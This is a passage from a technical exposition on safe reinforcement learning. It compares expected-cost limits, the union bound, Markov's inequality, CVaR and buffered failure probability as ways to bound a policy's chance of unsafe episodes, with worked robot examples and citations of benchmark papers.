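Another test used a simulated lunar lander, which had to stay below a speed of 0.9 for up to 1,000 steps. The required probability of a safe episode was 95%. Each method had ten training runs, and each trained policy flew 200 test episodes. The average share of safe episodes was

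- 84.3% without a safety constraint,
- 89.0% with a limit on the expected total cost,
- 93.3% with the simple version of the probability method,
- 95.3% with the improved version.

The improved version also earned nearly as much reward as the unconstrained policy. With a limit on the expected total, the policy earned about as much as the simple version but was less safe.

A policy that met the strict limit would be safe in at least 95% of episodes, so the training that reached 89.0% either used a looser limit or did not satisfy the strict one. This result therefore does not measure how conservative the union bound is. The strict limit would also be difficult to train on, because it allows only 0.05 unsafe steps per episode, or about one step in 20,000, and a learner needs many episodes to tell whether it is above or below that rate.

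Chen and colleagues also used two navigation tasks from Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. They trained ten policies per method and evaluated each five times.

| Training method | PointGoal1: return | PointGoal1: safety | CarGoal1: return | CarGoal1: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.79 | 80.59% | 17.65 | 79.88% |
| Limit on expected total cost | 5.63 | 89.39% | 7.85 | 89.38% |
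| Limit on probability of failure | 6.76 | 94.30% | 14.62 | 99.06% |

The probability method did better on both measures in both tasks, but its advantage in return on PointGoal1 is small compared with the standard deviations of about 6. The methods also used different learning algorithms, so the constraint may not explain all of the difference. Chen and colleagues explain the results by their theorem, which can account for a lower return under the strict limit but not for lower safety.

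It is also unclear whether the safety percentages count episodes or steps. Shares of 50 episodes would be multiples of 2%, and these are not, so either each evaluation covered several episodes or the figures are averages over steps. If they are averages over steps, a policy that scores 99% could still fail in every episode, by taking one unsafe step in each 100.

### Counting unsafe steps with a discount

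A discount makes the count smaller, so the union bound no longer gives a guarantee without a correction. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive a correction for a method they use to train a humanoid robot and a small drone. They first considered an indicator cost for the whole episode, but it tended to stall learning, possibly because it is sparse. They therefore trained on a discounted count of unsafe steps, and found that a discount factor below 1 worked better in practice.

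Their step cost is 1 − δ/(T + 1) in an unsafe state and −δ/(T + 1) in a safe one, and the constraint requires the expected discounted total to be at most zero. Moving the constant part to the other side turns this into a budget for the discounted count:

E[Σ γ^t U_t] ≤ (δ/(T + 1))·(1 + γ + … + γ^T),

where the sum runs over the steps 0 to T and U_t is 1 if the system is unsafe at step t and 0 if it is not. With γ = 1 this is E[N] ≤ δ, and the union bound guarantees a probability of failure of at most δ. For smaller γ, their Proposition 4 gives the weaker guarantee

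P(N ≥ 1) ≤ δκ(γ), with κ(γ) = (1 − γ^(T+1)) / ((T + 1)(1 − γ)γ^T).

By the union bound, the probability of failure is at most E[N], the expected number of unsafe steps. The smallest discount weight is γ^T, so E[N] is at most 1/γ^T times the expected discounted count, the same correction as for a single discounted cost. Substituting the budget for the discounted count and summing the powers of γ gives the bound δκ(γ).

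For δ = 0.02, the guarantee takes the following values.

| γ | 100 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.034 | 0.60 | 46 |
| 0.999 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| 0.9999 | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

At γ = 0.99 and 100 steps, the guaranteed ceiling rises from 2% to 3.4%, which many designers would accept. For 1,000 steps the ceiling is about 46, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. The columns for 500 and 1,000 steps match the episode lengths of the humanoid and drone tasks used by Mestres and colleagues, which ran for 10 seconds at 50 and 100 actions a second, respectively.

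The value of 46 reflects the small weight that discounting gives to late steps, not just a crude proof. At γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, the budget for the discounted count is about 0.002. A policy can stay within this budget if it is unsafe once in every episode, at any step from 619 onwards, or if it spends the last 37 steps of every episode in the unsafe region. But the same budget allows an unsafe step at the start of only about one episode in 500, which is ten times stricter than the tolerance of 0.02.

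Mestres and colleagues say the excess over δ is of order δT(1 − γ), and correctly add that it vanishes for a fixed T as γ approaches 1. This expression omits the factor 1/γ^T in their full bound. The factor is close to 1 when T(1 − γ) is small, but at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps the short expression gives 0.2, while the actual excess in the guarantee is about 46, so a designer should compute κ(γ) itself.

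Dividing the constant δ/(T + 1) in the step cost by κ(γ) restores the exact guarantee. The whole discounted budget then becomes δγ^T. For 1,000 steps at γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.02, this is about 0.0000009, so a policy could be unsafe at the first step in fewer than one episode in a million.

Discounting and repeated counting have opposite effects, but a designer cannot rely on them to cancel out. With 100 steps, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.02 as before, the constraint allows failures in up to 3.4% of episodes if each failure is one unsafe step at the very end, but in only about 0.1% if each fills the last 30 steps. A designer cannot tell from the discounted count alone which kind of failure a policy has.

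In their experiments, Mestres and colleagues used a smoothed version of the cost that starts to rise before the robot reaches the edge of the safe region, which encourages it to keep its distance. The smoothed cost is never lower than the original, so the guarantee still applies. They also plotted the share of episodes with at least one violation, which estimates P(N ≥ 1) directly. In the humanoid walking task, this share was substantially lower with their method than with PPO, a widely used training method without a safety constraint, and the reward was eventually comparable. In the squatting task, PPO with a well-chosen penalty for unsafe behaviour did about as well as their method, but they saw no clear way to choose the penalty in advance.

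They acknowledge that the theoretical guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed, and that their experiments did not meet some of the assumptions in the theory behind their training method. Proposition 4 requires only that the policy's true expected cost be within the budget, but the training method estimates that cost from a limited number of episodes, and its estimates are biased.

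## Turning an expected-cost limit into a probability bound with Markov's inequality

The union bound P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N] is a special case of Markov's inequality, which applies to any non-negative quantity. For an episode cost C and a limit ℓ above zero,

P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ E[C]/ℓ.

The proof compares C with a simpler cost, ℓ·1{C ≥ ℓ}, which is ℓ in episodes that reach the limit and 0 in all others.

1. In an episode with C ≥ ℓ, the simpler cost is ℓ, so C is at least as large.
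2. In an episode with C < ℓ, the simpler cost is 0, and C is at least as large because it is never negative.
3. C is therefore at least ℓ·1{C ≥ ℓ} in every episode, so its mean is at least ℓ·P(C ≥ ℓ). Dividing by ℓ gives the inequality.

The proof uses non-negativity only in step 2. Without it, very negative costs in some episodes could cancel very high ones in the mean. The bound also covers a chance constraint written with ">", because P(C > ℓ) is never larger than P(C ≥ ℓ).

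### The budget needed for a given tolerance

Markov's inequality guarantees a violation probability of at most ε if the mean cost is at most εℓ. For the warehouse robot, this limit is 0.05·10 = 0.5. The example policy has a mean cost of 0.56, which gives a bound of 0.056, slightly too high to certify the policy. The policy does meet the 0.05 tolerance, since its true violation probability is 0.02.

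If the designer sets the budget equal to ℓ, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. For example, with ℓ = 10, a policy whose cost is 11 in ten out of eleven episodes and 0 in the other has a mean cost of 10, so it meets the budget but exceeds ℓ in 91% of episodes.

The slack in the example has two sources. The mean is 0.56, while ℓ times the violation probability is only 0.2. Of the difference of 0.36, the scrapes account for 0.16, although they never break the limit. The other 0.20 arises because a knocked-over shelf costs 20, twice the limit. A designer who can track the running cost can remove either part:

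- Capping the episode cost at 10 leaves the event C ≥ 10 unchanged but lowers the mean to 0.36. The bound is then 0.036, which certifies the policy.
- Ignoring episodes that end below the limit lowers the mean to 0.40 and the bound to 0.04.
- Doing both turns the cost into ℓ times the indicator cost, and the bound equals the true probability, 0.02.

Knowing which costs can occur also tightens the bound. If the only possible costs are 0, 2 and 20, any cost above 10 must be 20, so the bound is 0.56/20 = 0.028. If the designer knows only that costs are whole numbers, the bound is 0.56/11, or about 0.051, slightly above the tolerance.

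Applying Markov's inequality to C² gives a looser bound in this case, P(C ≥ 10) ≤ E[C²]/100 = 0.083, because squaring puts even more weight on the episodes that cost 20. Applying it to a suitably shifted cost gives a tighter bound, and *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) explains how this leads to a limit on CVaR.

### What the mean leaves open

No bound that uses only the mean can be tighter than Markov's. For any p between 0 and 0.056, consider a policy that incurs a cost of 10 with probability p and (0.56 − 10p)/(1 − p) otherwise. Its mean cost is 0.56. The second value is nonnegative and below 10, so the policy reaches the limit with probability exactly p. The mean alone therefore cannot distinguish between these policies.

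| Episode cost | Mean | P(C ≥ 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 in every episode | 0.56 | 0 |
| 560 in one episode in 1,000, otherwise 0 | 0.56 | 0.001 |
| Running example | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| 10 in 5.6% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 0.56 | 0.056 |

The last policy's highest cost exactly equals the limit, so it is not a violation if only costs strictly above the limit (">") count. A policy that costs 10.1 in 5.54% of episodes has almost the same mean and does violate the limit.

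Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, criticize expected-cost limits for treating rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. They propose measuring safety during training by the average length of the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode. This distinguishes one long failure from many brief ones. The metric is still an average, so, as with expected cost, it is hard to tell from it how many episodes contain a long run.

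A high mean does imply some violations if the cost has a ceiling M. Episodes within the limit cost at most ℓ, and the others cost at most M. Hence E[C] ≤ ℓ·(1 − P(C > ℓ)) + M·P(C > ℓ), which rearranges to

P(C > ℓ) ≥ (E[C] − ℓ)/(M − ℓ).

This lower bound is positive only if the mean exceeds the limit. With ℓ = 10 and M = 20, a mean of 12 implies that at least 20% of episodes are violations. If an episode has 1,000 steps that each cost at most 1, M is 1,000, and the same limit and mean imply only that at least 0.2% are violations. Discounting lowers this ceiling. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, each step costs between 0 and 1 and the total is discounted, so M is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99. Without a ceiling there is no positive lower bound, because a mean of 12 could come from one episode in a million that costs 12 million while the rest cost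 nothing.

The threshold d, which that paper calls a "safety budget", limits the total cost of each run, not the mean across runs. A reader who mistook it for a limit on the mean would greatly underestimate the guarantee.

### Why training uses up the budget

If taking more risk earns more reward, a policy whose mean cost is below the budget is giving up reward. The usual training procedure lowers the weight λ on cost whenever the mean cost is below the budget, which in this case pushes the mean up towards the budget. A well-trained policy should therefore have a mean cost close to the budget.

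The classical result on this point comes from Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*. They studied systems such as communication networks, with limits on the long-run average cost per step. They assume that the policy with the highest reward breaks the budget and that some other policy stays strictly below it. Their argument has four steps:

1. For each weight λ, find a deterministic policy that maximizes average reward minus λ times average cost. As λ rises, the cost of this policy never rises.
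2. If the cost equals the budget at some λ, that policy is optimal for the constrained problem. Any other policy within the budget has no higher weighted score and no higher cost, so its reward cannot be higher either.
3. Otherwise the cost jumps across the budget at some critical λ. At that λ, two deterministic policies have the same weighted score, one above the budget and one below it.
4. Choosing between these two policies with a biased coin at every step keeps the weighted score the same. Some bias makes the average cost equal to the budget, and by the argument in step 2 the resulting policy is optimal.

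In a note added in proof, Beutler and Ross report the stronger result that some optimal policy chooses at random in at most one state, and only between two actions. Geibel and Wysotzki cite the same result for discounted totals and a fixed starting state. With several constraints, an optimal policy may need more randomness. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves that M constraints on discounted totals require at most M more actions than a deterministic policy uses. Ross (1989), in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, proves a similar result for long-run averages.

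These theorems show that an optimal policy with little randomness exists, but some problems need some randomness. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives a two-state example in which, for all but two starting distributions, the best policy that depends only on the current state is unique and random.

### Mixing a safe policy with a reckless one

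In a task that eventually ends, the agent can also randomize just once, before the episode starts. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) cites a result by Feinberg and Rothblum that, with one constraint, some optimal policy picks at random between two deterministic policies that differ in exactly one state, then follows the chosen one throughout. *Splitting randomized stationary policies in total-reward Markov decision processes* (2012) gives an efficient algorithm for turning a randomized policy into a mixture of deterministic ones.

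One state can make a large difference, such as the junction where the warehouse robot either takes the long way round or cuts through the space where people work. Suppose the long way costs nothing and the short cut always costs r, which is above the limit. A policy that takes the short cut in a fraction q of episodes has a mean cost of qr, which equals the budget d when q = d/r. Every short cut is a violation, so q is also the violation probability.

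| Budget on the mean | Markov bound at ℓ = 10 | Violations if the short cut costs 11 | Violations if it costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 9.1% | 5% |
| 5 | 50% | 45% | 25% |
| 10 | 100% | 91% | 50% |

A mixture of this kind comes closest to the Markov bound when the reckless episodes cost only slightly more than ℓ. Training on an expected cost does not target that case, because ℓ does not appear in the problem. The result depends instead on how much reward the robot gains per unit of cost. Suppose the robot can use at most one of three shortcuts per episode, and the budget is 0.5.

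| Cost of the short cut | Extra reward | Extra reward per unit of cost | Share of episodes the budget allows | Extra reward per episode on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 25% | 0.150 |
| 11 | 4.4 | 0.40 | 4.5% | 0.200 |
| 20 | 7.0 | 0.35 | 2.5% | 0.175 |

The best policy takes the cost-11 short cut in 4.5% of episodes and the long way in the rest, which is close to the worst case for a limit of 10. If the cost-2 short cut earned a reward of 1.0 instead of 0.6, it would give the most reward per unit of cost, and the best policy would never break the limit. A designer therefore has good reason to expect an optimized policy to use its whole cost budget, but how often it breaks the limit depends on the task.

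### An example with damage of 5 on average

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) compares an expected-cost limit with a limit that must hold with probability 1. In its example, an agent chooses between left and right. Going left earns a reward of 1, does one unit of damage and returns the agent to the same choice. Going right ends the episode.

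If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, which requires keeping track of the damage so far. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot do this, and the only such policy that meets the limit always goes right and earns nothing.

If the only constraint is that expected damage be at most 5, a policy without memory can go left with probability 5/6 at each choice. The expected number of left moves is then (5/6)/(1/6) = 5, which exactly meets the limit. Damage exceeds 5 whenever the first six choices are all left, which has probability (5/6)^6, or about 33%. In 2.6% of episodes the damage is 20 or more.

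Castellano and colleagues plotted histograms of the damage per episode for several values of the expected-damage limit. The policy with the probability-1 limit always did exactly 5 units of damage, while the damage under the expected-cost policy varied widely. They conclude that a policy can be optimal under an expected-cost limit and still be very unsafe when deployed.

However, the expected-cost limit does not force the agent to behave this way. The following three policies all satisfy the limit and earn the same average reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over another.

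| Policy | Mean reward | Mean damage | Probability of damage above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left exactly five times | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Go left with probability 5/6 at each choice | 5 | 5 | 33% |
| Go left six times in 5/6 of episodes, otherwise never | 5 | 5 | 83% |

The third policy reaches the Markov bound, because damage above 5 means damage of at least 6, and 5/6 is about 83%. The second results from the common restriction to memoryless policies. As Castellano and colleagues note, this restriction does not reduce the achievable expected reward under an expected-cost limit, but it rules out the safest of the three policies.

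The memoryless policy also shows how conservative a Markov budget can be. For Markov's inequality to guarantee that damage exceeds 5 with probability at most 5%, the mean must be at most 0.05·6 = 0.3. A memoryless policy would meet the 5% tolerance with a mean of up to about 1.54. At a mean of 0.3, its damage exceeds 5 in only about one episode in 6,600.

In a second version of the example, going left does damage with probability 0.6. The expected-cost policy then goes left more often, but its total damage has the same distribution as before, so it still exceeds 5 in 33% of episodes. The policy with the probability-1 limit goes left until it has done 5 units of damage, and always earns at least 5.

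To enforce a probability-1 limit in larger tasks, Castellano and colleagues add the remaining damage budget to the state. For each action they compute the smallest remaining budget with which the agent can take it safely, assuming the worst possible outcome at every later step. This requires knowing which outcomes are possible, but not how likely they are. With a simulator that can start from any state, the number of samples needed for each state and action is

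(1/μ)·ln(2S²A/δ),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, μ the probability of the rarest possible outcome and δ the chance of missing one. With 100 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, this is about 1,430 samples if μ is 0.01, but about 14 million if μ is one in a million. The method is therefore expensive when the accidents that matter are very rare. If some damage is possible whatever the agent does, there may also be no policy that meets the limit.

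### Cost limits in standard benchmarks

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Safety Gym and proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard approach to safe exploration. As one motivating example, they say a robot working with people should never injure them. But their standard formulation limits expected cost to a threshold that a person chooses. They mention chance constraints and CVaR constraints as possible extensions.

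*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) also limits the mean episode cost, in 38 tasks that include robot control and simulated driving. The paper ranks safety first among its criteria for judging methods and describes it as not violating any safety constraint, but its formal constraint limits only the average cost.

For any threshold d on the mean, Markov's inequality implies that at most half of episodes can cost 2d or more, and at most one in twenty can cost 20d or more. Take a threshold of 25 as an illustration, with 1,000 steps per episode and a cost of 1 for each unsafe step. A policy that meets this threshold could

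- be unsafe on 25 steps of every episode,
- be unsafe on 500 steps in 5% of episodes, or
- be unsafe on every step in 2.5% of episodes.

A threshold of 25 on the expected number of unsafe steps does not limit the share of episodes with at least one unsafe step, and neither does any other threshold of 1 or more. To guarantee that at most 5% of episodes have more than 25 unsafe steps, the designer would have to lower the threshold to 1.3.

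Some papers report the spread of costs as well as the mean. In *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022) tested a training method on five robot tasks where the episode cost is the number of violations, such as collisions with obstacles. Their box plots show costs over the last 20% of training. For their method, even the third quartile was below the target threshold, which they take as a sign that the method satisfies the constraint state by state and not just on average.

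A third quartile below the threshold means about three-quarters of the plotted costs were below it, so up to a quarter may have been above. With a tolerance of 5%, the relevant figure would be the 95th percentile. If each plotted cost is an average over several episodes, the plot can also hide episodes with high costs, because averages vary less than single-episode costs.

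## Using a CVaR limit to bound the violation probability

Markov's inequality narrowly fails to certify the warehouse robot's policy, partly because the scrapes raise the mean cost. CVaR averages the cost over only the worst 5% of episodes, which leaves out most of the scrapes, but a limit on it still guarantees that the violation probability stays within the tolerance.

### The formula for CVaR

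Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (2000), proposed minimising CVaR instead of VaR when choosing a financial portfolio. Their method uses the formula

CVaR = min over η of { η + E[(C − η)+]/ε }.

Here (x)+ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, so (C − η)+ is the amount by which an episode's cost C exceeds a threshold η. The formula divides the mean excess by ε, adds η, and takes the minimum over all values of η. In 2002, Rockafellar and Uryasev extended this approach to distributions with atoms, such as the robot's.

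| Threshold η | Mean excess E[(C − η)+] | η + mean excess/0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 10.2 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 14.0 |
| 20 | 0 | 20.0 |

The lowest total is 9.2, the same CVaR found earlier by splitting the atom. We don't have to split the atom here, because a scrape has no excess over a threshold of 2 and so adds nothing to the mean excess, however many scrapes are in the tail.

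The minimum is at η = 2, which is the VaR. Raising η slightly increases the threshold term by that amount and reduces the excess of every episode that costs more than η by the same amount. The total therefore changes at the rate 1 − P(C > η)/ε. It falls while more than a fraction ε of episodes cost more than η, and stops falling at the VaR. In the example, the rate is −1 between 0 and 2, where 10% of episodes cost more than η, and +0.6 between 2 and 20, where 2% do. The Stanford lecture slides *Chance constrained optimization* give the version for continuous distributions, which sets the derivative to zero. The minimisation gives both the VaR, which is the best threshold, and the CVaR, which is the total at that threshold.

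It remains to show that the lowest total is the mean cost of the worst fraction ε.

1. No cost is higher than η + (C − η)+. Averaging over the worst fraction ε, CVaR is at most η plus the mean excess within that fraction.
2. The episodes in that fraction cannot contain more excess than all episodes together, so their mean excess is at most E[(C − η)+]/ε. Every threshold therefore gives an upper bound on CVaR.
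3. At η = VaR the bound is exact. Every cost in the worst fraction is at least VaR, and no episode outside it has any excess.

### From the mean to CVaR to the violation probability

Two choices of η give the inequalities needed here. If C is never negative, (C − 0)+ is C itself, so η = 0 gives CVaR ≤ E[C]/ε. At η = VaR, CVaR equals VaR plus a term that cannot be negative, so VaR ≤ CVaR. Together,

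VaR ≤ CVaR ≤ E[C]/ε,

which in the example is 2 ≤ 9.2 ≤ 11.2. All three are amounts of cost, so we can compare each with ℓ. Since VaR ≤ ℓ is the same requirement as the chance constraint, we get

E[C] ≤ εℓ ⇒ CVaR ≤ ℓ ⇒ P(C > ℓ) ≤ ε.

The policy's CVaR is 9.2, so the CVaR condition certifies the policy for any limit ℓ of at least 9.2. Markov's inequality certifies it only when ℓ is at least E[C]/ε = 11.2, so at ℓ = 10 only the CVaR condition is met. For limits between 2 and 9.2, the policy still meets the tolerance, but neither condition can be used to show this.

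The gap between 9.2 and 11.2 comes from the 50 scrapes in 1,000 episodes that lie outside the worst 5%. They add 0.10 to the mean, and therefore 2 to E[C]/ε. At ε = 0.05, the Markov condition multiplies every ordinary cost by 20. If the robot had an additional routine cost of 1 in each episode, CVaR would rise from 9.2 to 10.2, but E[C]/ε would rise from 11.2 to 31.2. The advantage of CVaR is therefore greatest for systems that always incur some small cost.

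A CVaR limit also works for costs that can be negative, since only the bound CVaR ≤ E[C]/ε requires C ≥ 0. Suppose a policy has a cost of 20 in half of its episodes and −20 in the rest. Its mean cost of 0 would pass any Markov budget, although half of its episodes break the limit. Its CVaR is 20, so the policy correctly fails the CVaR limit.

For an indicator cost C, limiting CVaR offers no improvement over limiting the mean. If the failure probability P(A) is at most ε, the worst ε fraction of outcomes contains every failure, so CVaR is P(A)/ε, which equals E[C]/ε. A designer who already has an indicator cost should limit its mean directly.

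The guarantee is for costs strictly above the limit. A policy that costs exactly 10 in every episode has a CVaR of 10 and never exceeds the limit, but P(C ≥ 10) is 1. This can happen only if ℓ is the highest cost that can occur:

- If VaR is below ℓ, every cost of ℓ or more is above VaR, so P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ ε.
- If VaR equals ℓ, then CVaR ≤ ℓ forces the two to be equal, which means that no episode costs more than ℓ.

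Requiring CVaR to be strictly below ℓ removes the exception. Designers should do this if they use the chance constraint of Chow and colleagues, which counts a cost equal to the limit as a violation. The Markov condition doesn't need a strict inequality, because it bounds P(C ≥ ℓ) directly.

### Two orderings that are easy to confuse

The chain above makes the expected-cost constraint the strictest of the three, while CVaR is often described as stricter than the mean. Both statements are correct, but they assume different budgets for the mean.

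In the chain, the budget is εℓ, or 0.5 in the example. If the mean and CVaR have the same limit ℓ instead, the CVaR limit implies the limit on the mean, because the average of the worst episodes cannot be lower than the average of all episodes. It also implies the chance constraint, as before. The limit on the mean and the chance constraint do not imply each other, and even together they do not imply the CVaR limit. The following policies show this for ℓ = 10 and ε = 0.05.

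| Episode cost | Mean | Violation probability | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in every episode | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 11 in half of episodes, otherwise 0 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 11 |
| 1,000 in 2% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 20 | 0.02 | 400 |
| 200 in 2% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 4 | 0.02 | 80 |

The policy that costs 11 half the time has a mean cost below 10 but violates the chance constraint. The policy that costs 1,000 in 2% of episodes meets the chance constraint but has a mean cost of 20. If it cost 200 in those episodes instead, it would meet both conditions and still have a CVaR of 80.

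The same table shows why neither implication in the chain can be reversed. A constant cost of 10 meets the CVaR limit, but its mean is twenty times the Markov budget. The policy that costs 200 in 2% of episodes meets the chance constraint but not the CVaR limit. The running example also shows the first failure at ℓ = 10 and the second at ℓ = 9, where its violation probability is still 0.02 but its CVaR of 9.2 exceeds the limit.

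If the budget d for the mean lies strictly between εℓ and ℓ, neither the budget nor the CVaR limit implies the other. For example, with d = 5, a constant cost of 10 meets the CVaR limit but exceeds the budget. A policy that costs 100 in 5% of episodes and 0 otherwise meets the budget, but its CVaR of 100 exceeds the limit.

So replacing E[C] ≤ 10 with CVaR ≤ 10 makes a requirement stricter, but replacing the Markov budget E[C] ≤ 0.5 with CVaR ≤ 10 makes it looser. To compare two reported limits, a reader needs to know the budget as well as the type of constraint.

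### The buffered probability

CVaR takes the tolerance as given and returns a cost. It is often more useful to fix ℓ and get a bound on the violation probability, as Markov's inequality does. For any threshold η below ℓ, an episode costs ℓ or more exactly when its excess over η is at least ℓ − η. The excess is never negative, so Markov's inequality applies to it and gives

P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ E[(C − η)+]/(ℓ − η).

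With η = 0 this is the ordinary Markov bound. The best threshold gives the buffered probability. For the warehouse robot at ℓ = 10, the bounds are

- 0.056 for η = 0,
- 0.051 for η = 1,
- 0.045 for η = 2,
- 0.049 for η = 3,
- 0.060 for η = 5.

The buffered probability is therefore 0.045, between the true probability of 0.02 and the Markov bound of 0.056. Raising the threshold η from 0 to 2 removes the scrapes from the mean excess. Raising it further removes nothing else useful and shrinks the denominator by bringing η closer to ℓ.

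The worst 4.5% of episodes have a mean cost of exactly 10. In 1,000 episodes, these are the 20 that cost 20 each and the 25 that cost 2 each, for a total of 450 across the 45 episodes. In *Estimation and Asymptotics for Buffered Probability of Exceedance*, Mafusalov, Shapiro and Uryasev (2015) use the word "buffer" for the outcomes below the limit, which here are the 25 scrapes.

If we require the bound to be at most ε and rearrange, we get η + E[(C − η)+]/ε ≤ ℓ, which is the CVaR limit again. Except when ℓ is the highest possible cost, the buffered probability is therefore the smallest tolerance at which the policy meets a CVaR limit of ℓ. The robot's CVaR is 10 at a tolerance of 0.045 and 11 at 0.04.

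The formula and the definition differ in that edge case. At ℓ = 20, the smallest value of the bound is 0.02, which is P(C ≥ 20), but Mafusalov and colleagues set the buffered probability to 0, which is P(C > 20). Readers who compute the buffered probability with the formula should check this case separately.

The idea comes from structural engineering. Rockafellar and Royset (2010), in *On buffered failure probability in design and optimization of structures*, object that the ordinary failure probability treats slight and catastrophic failures alike. They compare two designs for a structure that carries a load of 100. Both have a mean strength of 150 and a failure probability of about 0.00043. One has a normally distributed strength with a standard deviation of 15, and falls short of the load by more than 2 with probability 0.00026. The other can fall short by at most 1.6. The buffered failure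 probability is the probability of the lower tail whose mean strength is 100. It is about 0.0011 for the first design and 0.00096 for the second, so it is slightly lower for the design with milder failures.

Mafusalov and Uryasev (2018), in *Buffered probability of exceedance*, extended the buffered probability to any threshold and showed that it equals one minus the inverse of CVaR, where CVaR is a function of the confidence level. A practical advantage is that it does not jump as ℓ changes, except possibly at the highest cost. The robot's violation probability drops from 0.10 to 0.02 as ℓ passes 2, because scrapes stop counting as violations, but its buffered probability is about 0.28 on both sides of 2. A small change in an arbitrary limit therefore cannot change the reported figure much, though at this limit the figure is far above the true probability.

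### Why no other convex function gives a tighter bound

Markov's inequality and the buffered probability both replace the indicator of a violation with a function that is at least as large and easier to handle. In *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006) ask which convex replacement gives the lowest bound. A function is convex if its graph never lies above the line segment between any two of its points.

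Replacing the chance constraint with a convex one makes optimisation tractable. In the problems considered, the cost is convex in the decision variables, such as the amounts invested in several assets, for every random outcome. The choices that satisfy the chance constraint may still form a set with gaps or dents, in which a solver can get stuck at a poor solution. The choices that satisfy the convex replacement form a convex set, so a solver can find the best of them.

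Write z for the scaled distance from the limit, (C − ℓ)/t, where t is any positive number. Nemirovski and Shapiro consider every function ψ(z) that is convex, never negative and never decreasing, equals 1 at z = 0 and is greater than 1 for positive z. Such a function is at least 1 whenever the cost reaches the limit, so

P(C > ℓ) ≤ E[ψ((C − ℓ)/t)],

and one may choose the t that makes the right side smallest. The best function is ψ(z) = (1 + z)+, which is zero up to −1 and then rises in a straight line through 1 at z = 0. The proof uses the tangent at that point.

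1. A convex function never lies below its tangent. Let a be the slope of ψ at 0, or the slope just to the right if ψ has a corner there. Then ψ(z) ≥ 1 + az for every z.
2. Since ψ is never negative either, ψ(z) ≥ (1 + az)+.
3. The slope a cannot be negative, because ψ never decreases. If a is 0, ψ is at least 1 everywhere, and the bound says only that the probability is at most 1.
4. If a is positive, (1 + az)+ satisfies all the conditions itself and gives a bound at least as low as ψ does. The factor a merely rescales z, which the choice of t already allows. So (1 + z)+ is at least as good as any other function.

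Setting t = ℓ − η turns (1 + (C − ℓ)/t)+ into (C − η)+/(ℓ − η). Minimizing the bound over t therefore gives the buffered probability, and requiring this probability to be at most ε gives the CVaR limit.

For the warehouse robot, the best bound on the violation probability is 0.045 with (1 + z)+, 0.082 with the squared function ((1 + z)+)² and 0.285 with the exponential function e^z. In an optimisation problem, the choice of function can make only a small difference to the result. An example in the Stanford slides maximises revenue over five decision variables and requires ten random constraints to all hold at once with probability 0.9. The maximum revenue was 3.60 with the CVaR condition and 3.43 with the squared function.

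#### Limits of the result

Capping the robot's episode cost at 10 before applying Markov's inequality gave a bound of 0.036, which is lower than the buffered probability. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only convex functions. A capped cost is not convex because it stops rising at 10.

Whether a designer should insist on convexity depends on the problem. The cost of an episode is generally not a convex function of a neural network's weights, so a CVaR limit does not make training such a policy a convex problem. Convexity also does not extend to choosing at random between policies. Suppose one policy always costs 10 and another costs 100 in 0.5% of episodes and 0 otherwise. Each has a CVaR of 10 at ε = 0.05. A robot that flips a fair coin before each episode to choose between them has a CVaR of 14.5, because its worst 5% of episodes combines the costs of 100 with many costs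 of 10. The mean and the violation probability of such a mixture are the averages of the two policies' values.

The bound can also be difficult to calculate. Nemirovski (2012), in *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints*, calls CVaR the least conservative approximation in this family, but says it usually has an exact formula only when the random quantities have a moderate number of possible values. Otherwise one has to simulate, which he considers completely impractical for very small ε. If ε is one in 100,000, the worst fraction that CVaR averages over contains only ten of a million simulated episodes. Nemirovski and Shapiro therefore develop the exponential function further. Its bound is looser, but its mean is easy to compute when the cost is a weighted sum of independent random quantities.

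### Training with η as an extra variable

For a fixed threshold η, the expression η + E[(C − η)+]/ε is a constant plus an ordinary expected cost, which the system incurs once at the end of the episode. Chow and colleagues use this to train under a CVaR limit. They treat η as an additional variable, adjust it together with the policy, and require

η + E[(C − η)+]/ε ≤ ℓ.

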